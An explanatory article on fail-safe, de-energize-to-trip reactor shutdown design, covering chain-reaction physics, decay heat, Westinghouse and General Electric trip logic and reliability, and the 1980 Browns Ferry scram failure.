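# Fail-safe de-energize-to-trip design and passive reactor shutdown

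## What fail-safe shutdown means and the reactor physics behind it

A control rod held up by an electromagnet falls when the current stops, so a blackout at a nuclear plant can drop the rods into the reactor, as designers intend. But a blackout can also stop the electric pumps that cool the reactor.

Fail-safe shutdown means building a machine so that it stops if it loses power, pressure or the signal that permits it to run. In a reactor, control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going, and inserting them rapidly is called a trip, or scram. In a de-energize-to-trip arrangement, a powered magnet holds the shutdown device back, so losing power releases it. An emergency pump is energize-to-actuate, meaning it needs both power and a signal to start. Train brakes and factory machines use the same two arrangements.

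The word "fail-safe" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), calls a component fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. A backup that must first start up does not qualify. The label has little meaning unless the failure is specified. For example, the magnet-held rod is fail-safe with respect to a power cut, but not with respect to a bent guide tube that catches it halfway down or a switch that sticks shut and keeps the current flowing.

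A jammed rod is a dangerous failure, one that prevents a safety function from working when needed. A blown fuse in the magnet's supply causes a spurious trip, in which the reactor shuts down although no hazard is present. Designers who choose de-energize-to-trip accept some extra spurious trips in exchange for fewer dangerous failures. For a power reactor, this tradeoff is usually worthwhile, since an unneeded trip results in lost electricity generation and a restart.

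Fault-tolerant design, by contrast, aims to keep a machine running through a failure. An aircraft in flight has no safe "off" state, so its designers fit more than one engine and make sure it can still fly if one fails. The IAEA treats fault tolerance as a matter of degree and advises against calling a design "fault-tolerant" except in comparison with another. A reactor needs both approaches. Its chain reaction can be safely shut off, but its cooling must continue because fission products left in the fuel keep producing heat.

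### The chain reaction and why people can control it

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fission releases energy and two or three new neutrons. The chain reaction sustains itself if, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. The effective multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the previous generation. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, which means only that its power is steady. Power rises when k is above 1 (supercritical) and falls when k is below 1 (subcritical).

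Most reactors also contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, follows 1,000 neutrons through one generation in such a reactor. Fast neutrons cause a few fissions, which add 40 neutrons. Then 140 leak out of the core before they have slowed, and nuclei capture 180 as they slow. Another 100 leak out after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions release 1,000 new neutrons, so k is exactly 1.

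The margin is thin. If a control rod catches just one of those 495 neutrons, the next generation starts with 998 and k falls to 0.998. Engineers usually express the departure from criticality as reactivity, written ρ:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

Reactivity is about +0.0020 when k is 1.002 and about −0.0020 when k is 0.998. DOE calculates that 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after fifty generations when k is 1.002.

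How fast power changes depends on how long a neutron generation lasts, and delayed neutrons make the average generation much longer. More than 99 percent of neutrons are prompt, emitted at the instant of fission. The rest are delayed, emitted seconds or minutes later as certain fission fragments decay. *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, part of the online physics reference HyperPhysics, gives an example at k = 1.001, where power doubles in 693 generations. With prompt neutrons alone and a generation time of 0.001 seconds, doubling takes 0.693 seconds. If 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive an average of 14 seconds late, the mean generation time rises to about 0.092 seconds and the doubling time to 63.8 seconds. After ten seconds, power would have grown by about 11 percent with the delayed neutrons and about 22,000-fold without them.

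*Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, another training text, puts the prompt generation time at about 0.00005 seconds, one-twentieth of the value in the example, and concludes that nobody could control a reactor that ran on prompt neutrons alone.

Averaging prompt and delayed neutrons works only while the chain reaction depends on the delayed ones. Once reactivity equals the delayed-neutron share, prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, a condition called prompt criticality, and power rises on the prompt timescale. Reactivity can be measured against this limit in dollars, a unit the European Nuclear Society defines in relation to the delayed-neutron share. Adding one dollar of reactivity takes a critical reactor to prompt criticality, and a cent is a hundredth of a dollar.

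The amount of reactivity in a dollar depends on the fuel. The delayed share is 0.0065 for uranium-235 but 0.0021 for plutonium-239, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*. A k of 1.002 is worth about 31 cents if all the fissions are in uranium-235, and about 95 cents if they are all in plutonium-239. A control rod slip that raised k to this level would leave almost no margin to prompt criticality in the plutonium, compared with a comfortable margin in the uranium.

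Delayed neutrons slow a fall in fission power as well as a rise. When the control rods go in, fission power drops steeply and then fades over several minutes, because the longest-lived group of their parent nuclei has a half-life of 55.7 seconds. After that, fission is no longer an important source of heat.

### Decay heat

The fission fragments remain, and most are radioactive. Control rods can stop the chain reaction, but not the heat these fragments give off as they decay. During operation, this decay heat makes up 6 to 7 percent of a reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, as Gupta and Forget (2026) note in *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC*. A plant of that size generates roughly 1,000 MW of electricity.

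A short formula gives a good idea of how the heat declines:

P/P₀ = 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown, and T is the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. For the 3,000 MW reactor after a year at full power, T is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, t^−0.2 is 0.194, and the second term is 0.032. The difference, 0.163, multiplied by 0.066 is 0.0107, so the decay heat is about 1 percent of full power.

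| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW |
| 10 days | 0.22% | 7 MW |

Decay heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Between one hour and one day after shutdown, it drops by little more than half. Spent fuel contains many radioactive substances, with half-lives from fractions of a second to many years, so its heat does not fall exponentially as that of a single substance would. As the short-lived substances decay, the longer-lived ones come to produce most of the heat. The formula gives a total for the first day equal to about nine minutes of heat at full power, enough to boil away more than 700 tonnes of water already at its boiling point.

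The formula is an approximation, and its origin is unclear. Textbooks commonly credit it to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports that it does not seem to appear in the papers usually cited for it. Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a teaching note on the formula's accuracy, calls it the Borst-Wheeler function. The note gives its range as 1 second to about 12 days after shutdown, and its error as within 20 percent of detailed calculations. For fuel that has cooled much longer, Argonne expects formulas of this type to overestimate decay heat by up to a factor of two.

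That is accurate enough to show the scale of the problem but not to license a plant. Way and Wigner's original method is too imprecise for present-day safety standards, according to *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020). Analysts now mostly add up the contributions of individual nuclides. The American standard for water-cooled reactors uses a sum of 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Decay Heat*.

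A reactor model can predict the chain reaction accurately and still be badly wrong about the decay heat that follows. Gupta and Forget tested a simplified list of 228 nuclides, which its developers had chosen because it reproduces k accurately, against a full list of more than 3,800. The short list drastically underestimated decay heat. Gupta and Forget looked for a few missing nuclides that would account for the gap, but found that they would have to add hundreds even to come close. They solved the problem by adding ten fictitious nuclides, each representing a large group of real ones.

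Fukushima is the standard example. When the earthquake struck on March 11, 2011, the control rods went in and fission stopped. KIT's *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011), a background note that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology issued a week later, estimated the decay heat in unit 1, the smallest of the three reactors it covered, at 92 MW at shutdown. After 44 minutes it was 19 MW, or 1.37 percent of full power, and the next morning it was still 10 MW, or 0.73 percent. Those percentages are somewhat higher than the formula gives for a year of operation. They match its first term alone, which treats the reactor as if it had been running forever. After one year at power, the second term subtracts nearly a third of the heat at the one-day mark. KIT's figures are therefore conservative, but the plant would not have survived even with the lower decay heat.

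The diesel generators started as planned and ran for about an hour, until the tsunami damaged the equipment that was carrying the heat away. If heat stays in the core, the fuel keeps getting hotter. According to KIT's note, the zirconium alloy tubes around the fuel oxidize rapidly above roughly 1,200 °C and melt at about 1,850 °C, and the fuel itself melts at 2,400 °C or more. Lack of cooling also melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though, according to HyperPhysics, the safety devices had shut the reactor down within 9 seconds.

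A safe shutdown therefore requires stopping fission and removing heat from the fuel for a long time afterwards. Cutting power to an electromagnet can stop fission by releasing control rods, which fall into the core under gravity. But a pump cannot help carry the heat away without power. GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article from Germany's reactor-safety organization, lists confining radioactive material as a third basic safety function. Confinement is much easier if the fuel has not melted.

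### Active, passive and inherent safety

An active safety system, such as an electric emergency pump, depends on outside power, signals or forces. A passive system relies on natural forces or stored energy, with little or no outside input, as when warm water rises and cooler water takes its place. Inherent safety eliminates a hazard through the choice of materials and basic design. For example, a plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire.

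The IAEA distinguishes passive devices from inherent characteristics, though people often confuse them. A passive device can still break, corrode or be deliberately interfered with, whereas an inherent characteristic, by the agency's definition, cannot fail. The agency advises against calling any whole power plant "inherently safe" because a reactor of practical size will always contain radioactive fission products and their decay heat. It also discourages the term "walkaway safe" and prefers designers to state a grace period, which is how long a plant stays safe with no human action.

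The agency sorts passive systems into four categories by how much outside help they need. Gravity-driven rods released by a trip signal are in the least passive category because the signal comes from outside the rods, even though they need no outside help to fall.

### The main types of reactor

To shut down safely, every fission reactor must stop its chain reaction and then remove its decay heat. The fuel, coolant and moderator determine how easily natural processes can do either.

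A pressurized water reactor keeps the water in its core under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. This water carries heat to a second circuit, which produces steam for the turbine. The water in the core serves as both coolant and moderator.

In a boiling water reactor, the water turns to steam in the core itself and then goes to the turbine. The Fukushima reactors were this type.

A sodium-cooled reactor carries its heat away in molten sodium, which stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure. Most such reactors are fast reactors, which have no moderator and run on neutrons that have not slowed down.

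Modern high-temperature gas-cooled reactors use helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. GRS describes one such plant, at Shidaowan in China, which heats its helium to 750 °C. The coolant in ordinary water-cooled reactors reaches at most about 330 °C. The Shidaowan plant holds its fuel in graphite balls 6 centimeters across, each containing 10,000 to 20,000 coated grains of uranium dioxide. Its core produces much less power per unit of volume than that of a pressurized water reactor, so less heat has to escape from any one place.

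A molten salt reactor uses hot liquid salt as its coolant, and in many designs the fuel is dissolved in the salt. Because this fuel is liquid, operators can drain it from the core into a tank whose shape cannot sustain a chain reaction.

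## How loss of power drops the control rods

In a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, electromagnetic drive mechanisms hold 40 to 60 clusters of control rods out of the core during full-power operation. All the current for those mechanisms passes through two circuit breakers in series, so if either breaker opens, every cluster falls into the core.

### From the sensor to the falling rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses high pressure as an example to teach the trip sequence. Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the coolant circuit. Each sensor belongs to a separate channel with its own power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a limit, which the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* gives as 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar).

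While the pressure stays below the limit, the bistable supplies a voltage to a relay in each of two logic cabinets, known as trains A and B. Each relay uses that power to hold an electrical contact closed. If the pressure reaches the limit, the bistable's output drops to zero and both contacts open.

The contacts form a network that carries current to an undervoltage coil, which keeps a trip breaker closed as long as the coil has power. Current still reaches the coil when one channel trips and opens its contact, but when a second channel trips, the coil loses power and the breaker opens. Train A controls one breaker and train B the other, so either train can drop the rods by itself. The relay version of this system needs about 750 relays and 4,000 contacts in a large plant. Most Westinghouse plants instead use solid-state logic cards, with an "undervoltage driver" card in each train to power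 the coil.

The rods typically take two to three seconds to fall. A 3.7-meter fall in a vacuum would take about 0.9 seconds, but water in the guide tubes slows the rods. Plant staff time the drops at each refueling or every 18 months, according to *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis for the NRC of Westinghouse protection systems.

The table follows the high-pressure trip through the parts that can fail.

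| Part | Effect of a cut wire or dead supply | Failure that could block a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reading typically falls to the bottom of its scale | Reading stays low or normal while pressure rises |
| Bistable | Output goes to zero and the channel trips | Output sticks on |
| Logic relay | Contact opens, as in a real trip | Contact sticks shut |
| Undervoltage driver card | Coil loses power and the breaker opens | Shorted transistor keeps powering the coil |
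| Undervoltage coil | Breaker opens | Dirt or wear jams the mechanism |
| Trip breaker | Drive mechanisms lose current and the rods fall | Breaker jams closed |
| Control rod | Rod falls | Rod sticks in its guide tube |

Sensors do not always fail safe. If a cut wire makes a pressure reading fall to zero, the low-pressure trip in that channel operates, but the high-pressure trip does not, so the channel no longer protects against high pressure. Operators compare the channels every 12 hours, which should reveal a reading that has dropped to zero, and the other three sensors can still trip the reactor in the meantime.

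Some parts of this chain keep their power during a blackout. The undervoltage coils in the NRC's example, for instance, run on 125-volt batteries. The rods fall because the motor-generator sets that supply their holding current run down, or because low voltage at the main coolant pumps triggers a trip first. Designers include batteries partly to avoid spurious trips. The design in the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two boiling water reactors planned in Texas, uses batteries with at least two hours' capacity to keep brief switchyard disturbances from causing a scram.

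Babcock & Wilcox, another American reactor maker, gave its rod drives a main and a secondary holding supply. Losing one supply does not drop the rods, which prevents some spurious trips, but an intended trip must interrupt both. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes two ways to do this. Breakers can disconnect both supplies, or the protection system can remove the control signals from the electronic switches that feed the drives, much as "safe torque off" does for a factory motor.

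### Two coils on one breaker

Each Westinghouse trip breaker also has a shunt trip coil which, unlike the undervoltage coil, normally carries no current and opens the breaker when energized. It needs power to work, but it can open a breaker whose undervoltage mechanism has jammed.

Originally only the operators' manual trip switches energized the shunt coil. After the breaker failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the NRC required automatic trip signals to energize it as well. The second breaker also provides a backup. In January 1983, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, dirt or corrosion jammed the undervoltage device on one breaker at Salem 2, but the other opened and dropped the rods.

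The driver card could also fail dangerously, leaving its output transistor unable to switch off power to the undervoltage coil. By 1986 the NRC knew of five cards that had failed, and Westinghouse traced the failures to poor maintenance and testing. Technicians had accidentally short-circuited the coil, and the surge had damaged the transistor. NRC's *Issue 115* describes the remedy, a fuse link in the output circuit. A short circuit now blows the fuse, which cuts power to the coil. The breaker trips spuriously and stays open until someone replaces the card, so the failure is no longer hidden.

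### How a boiling water reactor drives its rods upward

In a boiling water reactor, the equipment that separates steam from water sits above the core, so the control rods enter from below. Gravity would pull them out, so General Electric's design pushes them in with stored pressurized water, which is released when power is lost.

Each rod has its own hydraulic unit. A second *Reliability Study*, on General Electric plants (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999), used Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania as its reference plant, which has 185 of these units. In each, compressed air holds two scram valves closed, and two small solenoid valves keep the air in place. When both solenoid valves lose power, the air escapes and the scram valves open. Water from a pressurized tank, called an accumulator, then pushes a piston and its rod upward. The water on the other side of the piston drains into a shared system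 of pipes and tanks called the scram discharge volume.

All the rods are fully inserted within a few seconds, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* (Lochbaum, 2013), an explainer from the Union of Concerned Scientists. If the valve from the accumulator fails to open, the reactor's own water pressure can still drive the rod in, but more slowly.

A leak in the air supply is a safe failure because it inserts rods. But if the discharge volume is already full, the water above the pistons has nowhere to go, and the rods may not insert fully. This happened to 76 of 185 rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama in 1980. Level switches therefore trip the reactor while the volume still has enough room for the water from a scram.

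General Electric's trip logic is called "one out of two taken twice." Four channels, A to D, monitor each condition. Channels A and C control one trip system, and B and D control the other. Either channel in a pair can trip its own system, but the rods move only if both systems trip. If A and C both detect low water, the result is a "half scram," in which one solenoid valve in every hydraulic unit loses power and the other still holds the air in. A full scram follows as soon as B or D trips.

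In this arrangement, a dead power supply to one trip system produces a half scram, and the reactor keeps running. Any single trip in the other system will then shut the reactor down, so a spurious scram is more likely until technicians restore the supply. If a sensor sticks at a normal reading, only the other sensor in its trip system can trip that system. Lochbaum gives the example of a badly calibrated level sensor that would not trip until the water had fallen below the fuel. The other three sensors would still cause a scram at the proper level.

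The design also includes two backup valves that work only when energized. Either one can shut off and vent the air supply to all the hydraulic units at once if the ordinary solenoid valves stick after losing power. The backup valves can't operate in a total loss of power, but the solenoid valves have already released the air in that case.

### Why plants vote, and what voting cannot fix

Voting reduces spurious trips without giving up too much protection. Suppose that the channels fail independently, and that at a given moment each has a probability p = 0.001 of being unable to trip and q = 0.01 of having tripped falsely.

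In one-out-of-two logic, either channel can trip the reactor. Both must fail to block a trip, but a single false signal is enough to cause one:

Dangerous failure: p² = 0.000001

Spurious trip: 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.0199

In two-out-of-three logic, two failed channels block a trip and two false signals cause one:

Dangerous failure: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

Spurious trip: 3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.000298

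In two-out-of-four logic, three channels must fail to block a trip, but two false signals still suffice to cause one:

Dangerous failure: 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

Spurious trip: 6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ ≈ 0.000592

Two-out-of-four looks clearly best. Its probability of dangerous failure is 750 times lower than that of two-out-of-three. It has twice as many spurious trips as two-out-of-three, but still far fewer than one-out-of-two.

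Most of that advantage depends on the channels failing independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a wrong calibration procedure or a bad batch of valve seats, disables several redundant parts. Suppose 5 percent of each channel's dangerous failure probability, p = 0.001, comes from causes that disable every channel together. Whatever the voting logic, that adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 per million, to the system's probability of dangerous failure. The independent part of p falls to 0.00095.

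| Logic | Spurious trips, per million | Dangerous failures if independent, per million | Dangerous failures with 5% common cause, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 19,900 | 1 | 50.9 |
| Two-out-of-three | 298 | 3 | 52.7 |
| Two-out-of-four | 592 | 0.004 | 50.0 |
| One-out-of-two twice | 396 | 2 | 51.8 |

The four designs are now almost equally likely to fail dangerously. Shared causes account for about 95 percent of dangerous failures in two-out-of-three logic and more than 99.9 percent in two-out-of-four, so a fifth or sixth identical channel would barely reduce the risk. A different kind of trip device would help more, because the same fault is less likely to disable both kinds.

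A technician testing one of four channels can either trip it, so that one more signal shuts the reactor down, or bypass it, which leaves two-out-of-three logic. With the figures above, tripping the channel gives 29,700 spurious trips per million, compared with 298 for bypassing it. If failures were independent, bypassing the channel would raise the probability of dangerous failure from 0.001 to 3 per million. With the 5 percent common-cause share, it would rise only from 50 to about 53. Westinghouse obtained approval in 1986 to bypass channels during tests and to test them quarterly instead of monthly.

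How long a fault stays hidden also matters. The NRC estimated the probability that both undervoltage driver cards would be out of action from a shared cause with this formula:

U = βλT/2

Here β is the common-cause share, λ is each card's failure rate, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault arising at a random time goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. Five failures in 90 reactor-years, with two cards per reactor, gave a rate of 0.028 per card per year, or 3.17 per million hours. With a common-cause share of only 1 percent and a monthly test, U came to about 11 per million. Before the NRC counted those five failures, its figure had been 0.7 per million.

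### Logic that must keep pulsing

In ordinary trip logic, a steady voltage indicates that conditions are normal, but a shorted transistor can also produce a steady voltage. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring a signal that keeps changing.

In the Westinghouse patent application *Pulsed multichannel protection system with saturable core magnetic logic units*, Cook and Gutman (1985) proposed sending clock pulses through a row of small magnetic rings. Each ring passes the pulses on only while a sensor channel supplies direct current to its control winding. A converter uses the pulses that get through the whole row to energize the undervoltage coils. If any sensor channel cuts off its current, the pulses stop at that channel's ring and the coils lose power.

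A stuck signal has the same effect because each ring acts like a transformer. Its output winding produces a voltage only when the magnetism in the ring changes, so an input stuck high or low produces no output. A fault that freezes the pulses therefore opens the breakers. This does not protect against a faulty sensor channel that keeps supplying direct current. Its ring keeps passing pulses, and the reactor still depends on the other channels to trip.

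Some nuclear plants used a device called a Laddic, a ladder-shaped piece of magnetic material. Without other currents, a pulse applied at the first rung returns through the nearest rung and never reaches the last one. Currents from healthy sensor channels block the rungs in between and force the pulse to the last rung, where it produces an output that helps prevent a trip. If one of those currents stops, the pulse returns through the unblocked rung and the output disappears.

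Cook and Gutman's voting logic also limits how many sensors can be bypassed. Bypassing one of the four sensors for a given condition changes the logic to two-out-of-three, and bypassing two changes it to one-out-of-two. An attempt to bypass a third trips the reactor.

### Why emergency cooling needs a signal to start

The Westinghouse protection system also starts the emergency cooling equipment, using many of the same sensors and logic cards. The driver card trips the reactor by switching off 48 volts to the undervoltage coil, while a different card starts emergency cooling by switching on 48 volts to a master relay, which energizes other relays that start the equipment.

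One reason is that the pumps need electricity anyway, so a start signal triggered by a loss of power would not start them. Designers focus instead on providing redundant batteries and diesel generators.

The other reason is that an unneeded start can cause damage. Emergency pumps that inject water into a healthy, pressurized reactor can overfill the coolant circuit and force water out through relief valves, one of which might then stick open. A needless containment spray soaks equipment throughout the building. Dropping the control rods unnecessarily is much less likely to create a new hazard. US rules allow for this difference by requiring a protection system that loses power to go either to a safe state or to one that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

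Energize-to-actuate equipment can fail without anyone noticing. A cut wire in a pump's starting circuit may go undetected until a test or an accident, unless a separate circuit monitors it. A cut wire in the trip circuit is evident because it trips a channel or opens a breaker.

### Measured reliability

American reactors have tripped often enough to test these designs, but too rarely to measure their reliability directly. From 1984, the year after the Salem failures, to 1995, Westinghouse plants had 1,845 unplanned trips and General Electric plants had 1,277, with no complete failure of the protection system in either group.

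A standard statistical method for zero failures counts half a failure, which gives 0.5/1,846, or about 270 per million, for Westinghouse. This is probably much too pessimistic. Eide and colleagues made more realistic estimates by modeling each system from the failure rates of its sensors, relays, valves and breakers. They sorted about 15,000 records for Westinghouse and 7,000 for General Electric, and counted only faults that could prevent a trip, so the results don't measure how often the systems trip spuriously.

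| Design | Chance of failing to trip automatically, per million demands | With a manual trip as backup, per million demands | Common-cause share of automatic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, pressurized water | 22 | 5.5 | About 95% |
| General Electric, boiling water | 5.8 | 2.6 | Over 99.9% |
| Combustion Engineering, pressurized water | 6.5–7.5 | 1.6 in one version | About 99% |

The Combustion Engineering figures come from a later study in the same series (NRC, 1998). The 90 percent ranges are wide and overlap, running from 5.8 to 57 per million for Westinghouse and from 1.8 to 14 per million for General Electric. The studies also defined failure differently. For Westinghouse, failure meant that 10 or more rod clusters did not fully insert, and for General Electric, that at least a third of the rods did not.

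The pair of undervoltage driver cards accounts for 46 percent of the Westinghouse total, or about 10 per million, close to the NRC's earlier estimate of 11. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the problem before restarting it. The trip breakers contribute only 7 percent, which Eide and colleagues attribute to better maintenance and the automatic shunt trip.

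A manual trip helps more when its signal bypasses components that the automatic trip relies on. At a Westinghouse plant, the operator's switch acts on the breakers without going through the driver cards, which cuts the estimated failure probability by about 75 percent. In the General Electric design, the manual signal still depends on the same relays and solenoid valves, and the reduction is only about 55 percent. An incident in 1984 showed that those valves could fail together, when unsuitable seating material affected all of them at one plant. According to Eide and colleagues, routine scram tests on a tenth of the rods every four months probably helped catch other slowly developing valve problems before they became serious.

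The low General Electric estimate depends partly on the backup valves, for which no failure data existed. The analysts assumed that plants tested these valves every 18 months and that they were about as reliable as the ordinary solenoid valves, and recommended verifying both assumptions. Without the backup valves, two failed relays out of eight, instead of four, could defeat the automatic scram.

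Later data on the Westinghouse cards are encouraging but sparse. In *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, Eide (2016) examined records from 1998 to 2015 and estimated that a logic card fails to respond in about 48 of every million demands, down from 380 in the older study. Undervoltage driver cards had one dangerous failure in 6,480 tests, which gives an estimate of roughly 230 per million for a single card. Eide did not calculate the chance of both cards failing together, but if 5 percent of the single-card figure came from shared causes, that chance would be about 12 per million, no better than the estimates from the 1980s and 1990s.

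## Scram failures at Browns Ferry and Salem and the rule that followed

For more than a decade before 1980, American regulators and the nuclear industry argued about whether a reactor's trip system could fail when needed. They called this an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), meaning a foreseeable disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. If the reactor keeps running after losing its normal cooling, rising pressure can damage pipes and emergency cooling valves, and the core can melt unless power falls within a few minutes.

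### The argument before the failures

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulators' advisory committee, pointed out that a common-cause failure could disable a trip system before a transient. By 1973 the regulatory staff wanted design changes to protect plants against anticipated transients without scram (ATWS). Reactor makers agreed that a failed scram could burst the reactor vessel or its piping, but they considered the probability negligible. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes a 1977 article from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute that called ATWS a "nonproblem."

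NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) estimated the chance of a failed scram at about 110 per million demands. EPRI's estimate was 3 per million. EPRI counted about 110,000 successful scrams, but it had estimated some 75,000 of these for naval reactors, whose records were classified. The NRC staff left out the naval reactors and included one failure that EPRI had excluded.

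That failure occurred at the Kahl plant in Germany in 1963, in a trip system supplied by General Electric. Technicians had replaced all the scram relays with new ones, in which a powered coil held each contact closed. The manufacturer had not properly cured a protective coating. The de-energize-to-trip design contributed to this dangerous failure because it kept the coils constantly energized, and their heat hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together. The relays passed their initial tests, and the fault was discovered only after about two weeks of operation.

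EPRI excluded Kahl because the manufacturer had since corrected the fault. The NRC staff replied with the example of a trip system that has ten hidden faults, each appearing once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk.

Operating experience could not settle the argument. To show with 50 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once per million demands, it must work N times in a row, where:

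(1 − 0.000001)^N = 0.5

N is about 693,000 tests, which would take 58,000 reactor-years at one test a month. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 250,000 reactor-years. The staff had nearly 700 reactor-years of relevant experience. They estimated that ATWS events with potentially serious consequences would occur about 200 times per million reactor-years. The proposed goal was one per million.

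Reactor makers were especially confident about the mechanical parts. They argued that rod drives would deteriorate at different rates, so routine tests would reveal a problem before many rods stuck. The NRC staff agreed that no known rod or drive failure had come close to preventing a scram.

The staff later stopped using a numerical goal to decide the matter because reviewers considered the probabilities too uncertain. In *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* (1979), Hanauer, an NRC official, described the existing risk as acceptably small but warned that it could become unacceptable. Hanauer also reported that the Three Mile Island accident had delayed a decision on pressurized water reactors.

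### Browns Ferry: the rods had nowhere to push their water

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama were shutting down the reactor to repair a feedwater leak. They had reduced power to about 35 percent when they started a manual scram at 1:31 a.m. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but most of those on the east side stopped partway. Of the 185 rods, 76 failed to insert fully.

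The electrical logic had worked. The operators had seen a blue light for every rod, which comes on only when both of the rod's scram valves are open (NRC, 1980). The plant's event recorder also showed that the solenoid valves had lost power. An electrical fault would not have disabled just one side of the core, because the designers had spread each of the four electrical groups evenly across it, but the water pipes were divided into east and west.

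At Browns Ferry, the scram discharge volume, which receives the water from above the rods' pistons, consisted mainly of two sets of wide pipes called headers, one set for each side of the core. If a header is almost full when a scram begins, its pressure quickly rises to match the pressure below the pistons, and the rods stop.

Lanik (1981) estimated in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* that the east header had room for only about 150 liters at the first scram, compared with roughly 1,100 liters when empty. A full stroke expels about 2.8 liters from each drive, so the 90 or so rods on that side needed about 250 liters, plus room for leakage past the seals.

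To make more room, the operators had to reset the scram, which closed the scram valves and let the header drain. They then scrammed the reactor again. The table uses the drain rate from later tests, about 44 liters a minute.

| Scram | Time | Draining time beforehand | Water drained | Rods still not fully inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual | 1:31:16 | – | – | 76 |
| 2, manual | 1:37:20 | 94 seconds | 69 liters | 59 |
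| 3, manual | 1:39:12 | 53 seconds | 39 liters | 47 |
| 4, automatic | 1:45:17 | 160 seconds | 117 liters | 0 |

The fourth scram worked because the header had drained for longer. It came automatically when an operator switched the high-water trip back on after bypassing it to allow the resets. The operators had also tried to drive the rods in one at a time, but an interlock that enforces a fixed order of rod movements at low power kept them from selecting any rod.

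The first scram had already made the core as a whole subcritical, and the NRC found no evidence of fuel damage, but readings from detectors in the core did not rule out that small regions had remained critical. In 1978 the NRC staff had estimated that inserting half the rods would almost certainly keep pressure within acceptable limits in an ATWS. At Browns Ferry 59 percent of the rods went in fully, although those that did not were concentrated on one side of the core.

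A high-water trip was meant to shut down the reactor before the header filled, but its level switches were in a separate tank on the west side, connected to the east header by about 46 meters of narrow pipe that dropped only half a meter. The tank could drain faster than this pipe filled it, so the header could fill while the tank stayed nearly empty. Lanik concluded that the switches could not protect the east header even with every pipe clear.

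Investigators never established where the water had come from. They suspected a blocked drain or vent line, but cut the pipes open and found nothing. Checks at other plants then revealed more faults, which NRC's *Issue 41* lists. Collapsed floats had disabled two of the four level switches at Hatch 2 in Georgia. At Peach Bottom 2 and 3, incorrect parts had disabled the backup scram valves. The low failure estimate for General Electric's trip system partly depends on these valves.

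### A slow loss of air

Compressed air holds the scram valves shut in these reactors, so a sudden loss of air inserts the rods. In August 1980 Carlyle Michelson, who directed the NRC's office for analyzing operating data, warned that a gradual loss might not insert them. He explained in a memo, attached to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-30* (1980), that the valves could open slightly as the pressure fell. Water would then leak past the drive seals into the discharge volume, too slowly to move the rods. The control room had no indicator for a partly open valve.

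Lanik thought the drives could leak an average of 7.6 liters a minute each without significant rod movement. With 185 drives, that is about 1,400 liters a minute, enough to fill the discharge volume of about 2,300 liters in less than two minutes. Lower leak rates were more likely, but they could also fill it eventually. If the rest of the air was then lost, the valves would open fully but the rods would not insert.

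Browns Ferry had lost its control air on August 18, 1978, while units 1 and 2 were at full power. Rods began to drift inward, and the operators scrammed both reactors successfully. Michelson thought this might have been a close call, because the discharge volumes were filling as the rods drifted.

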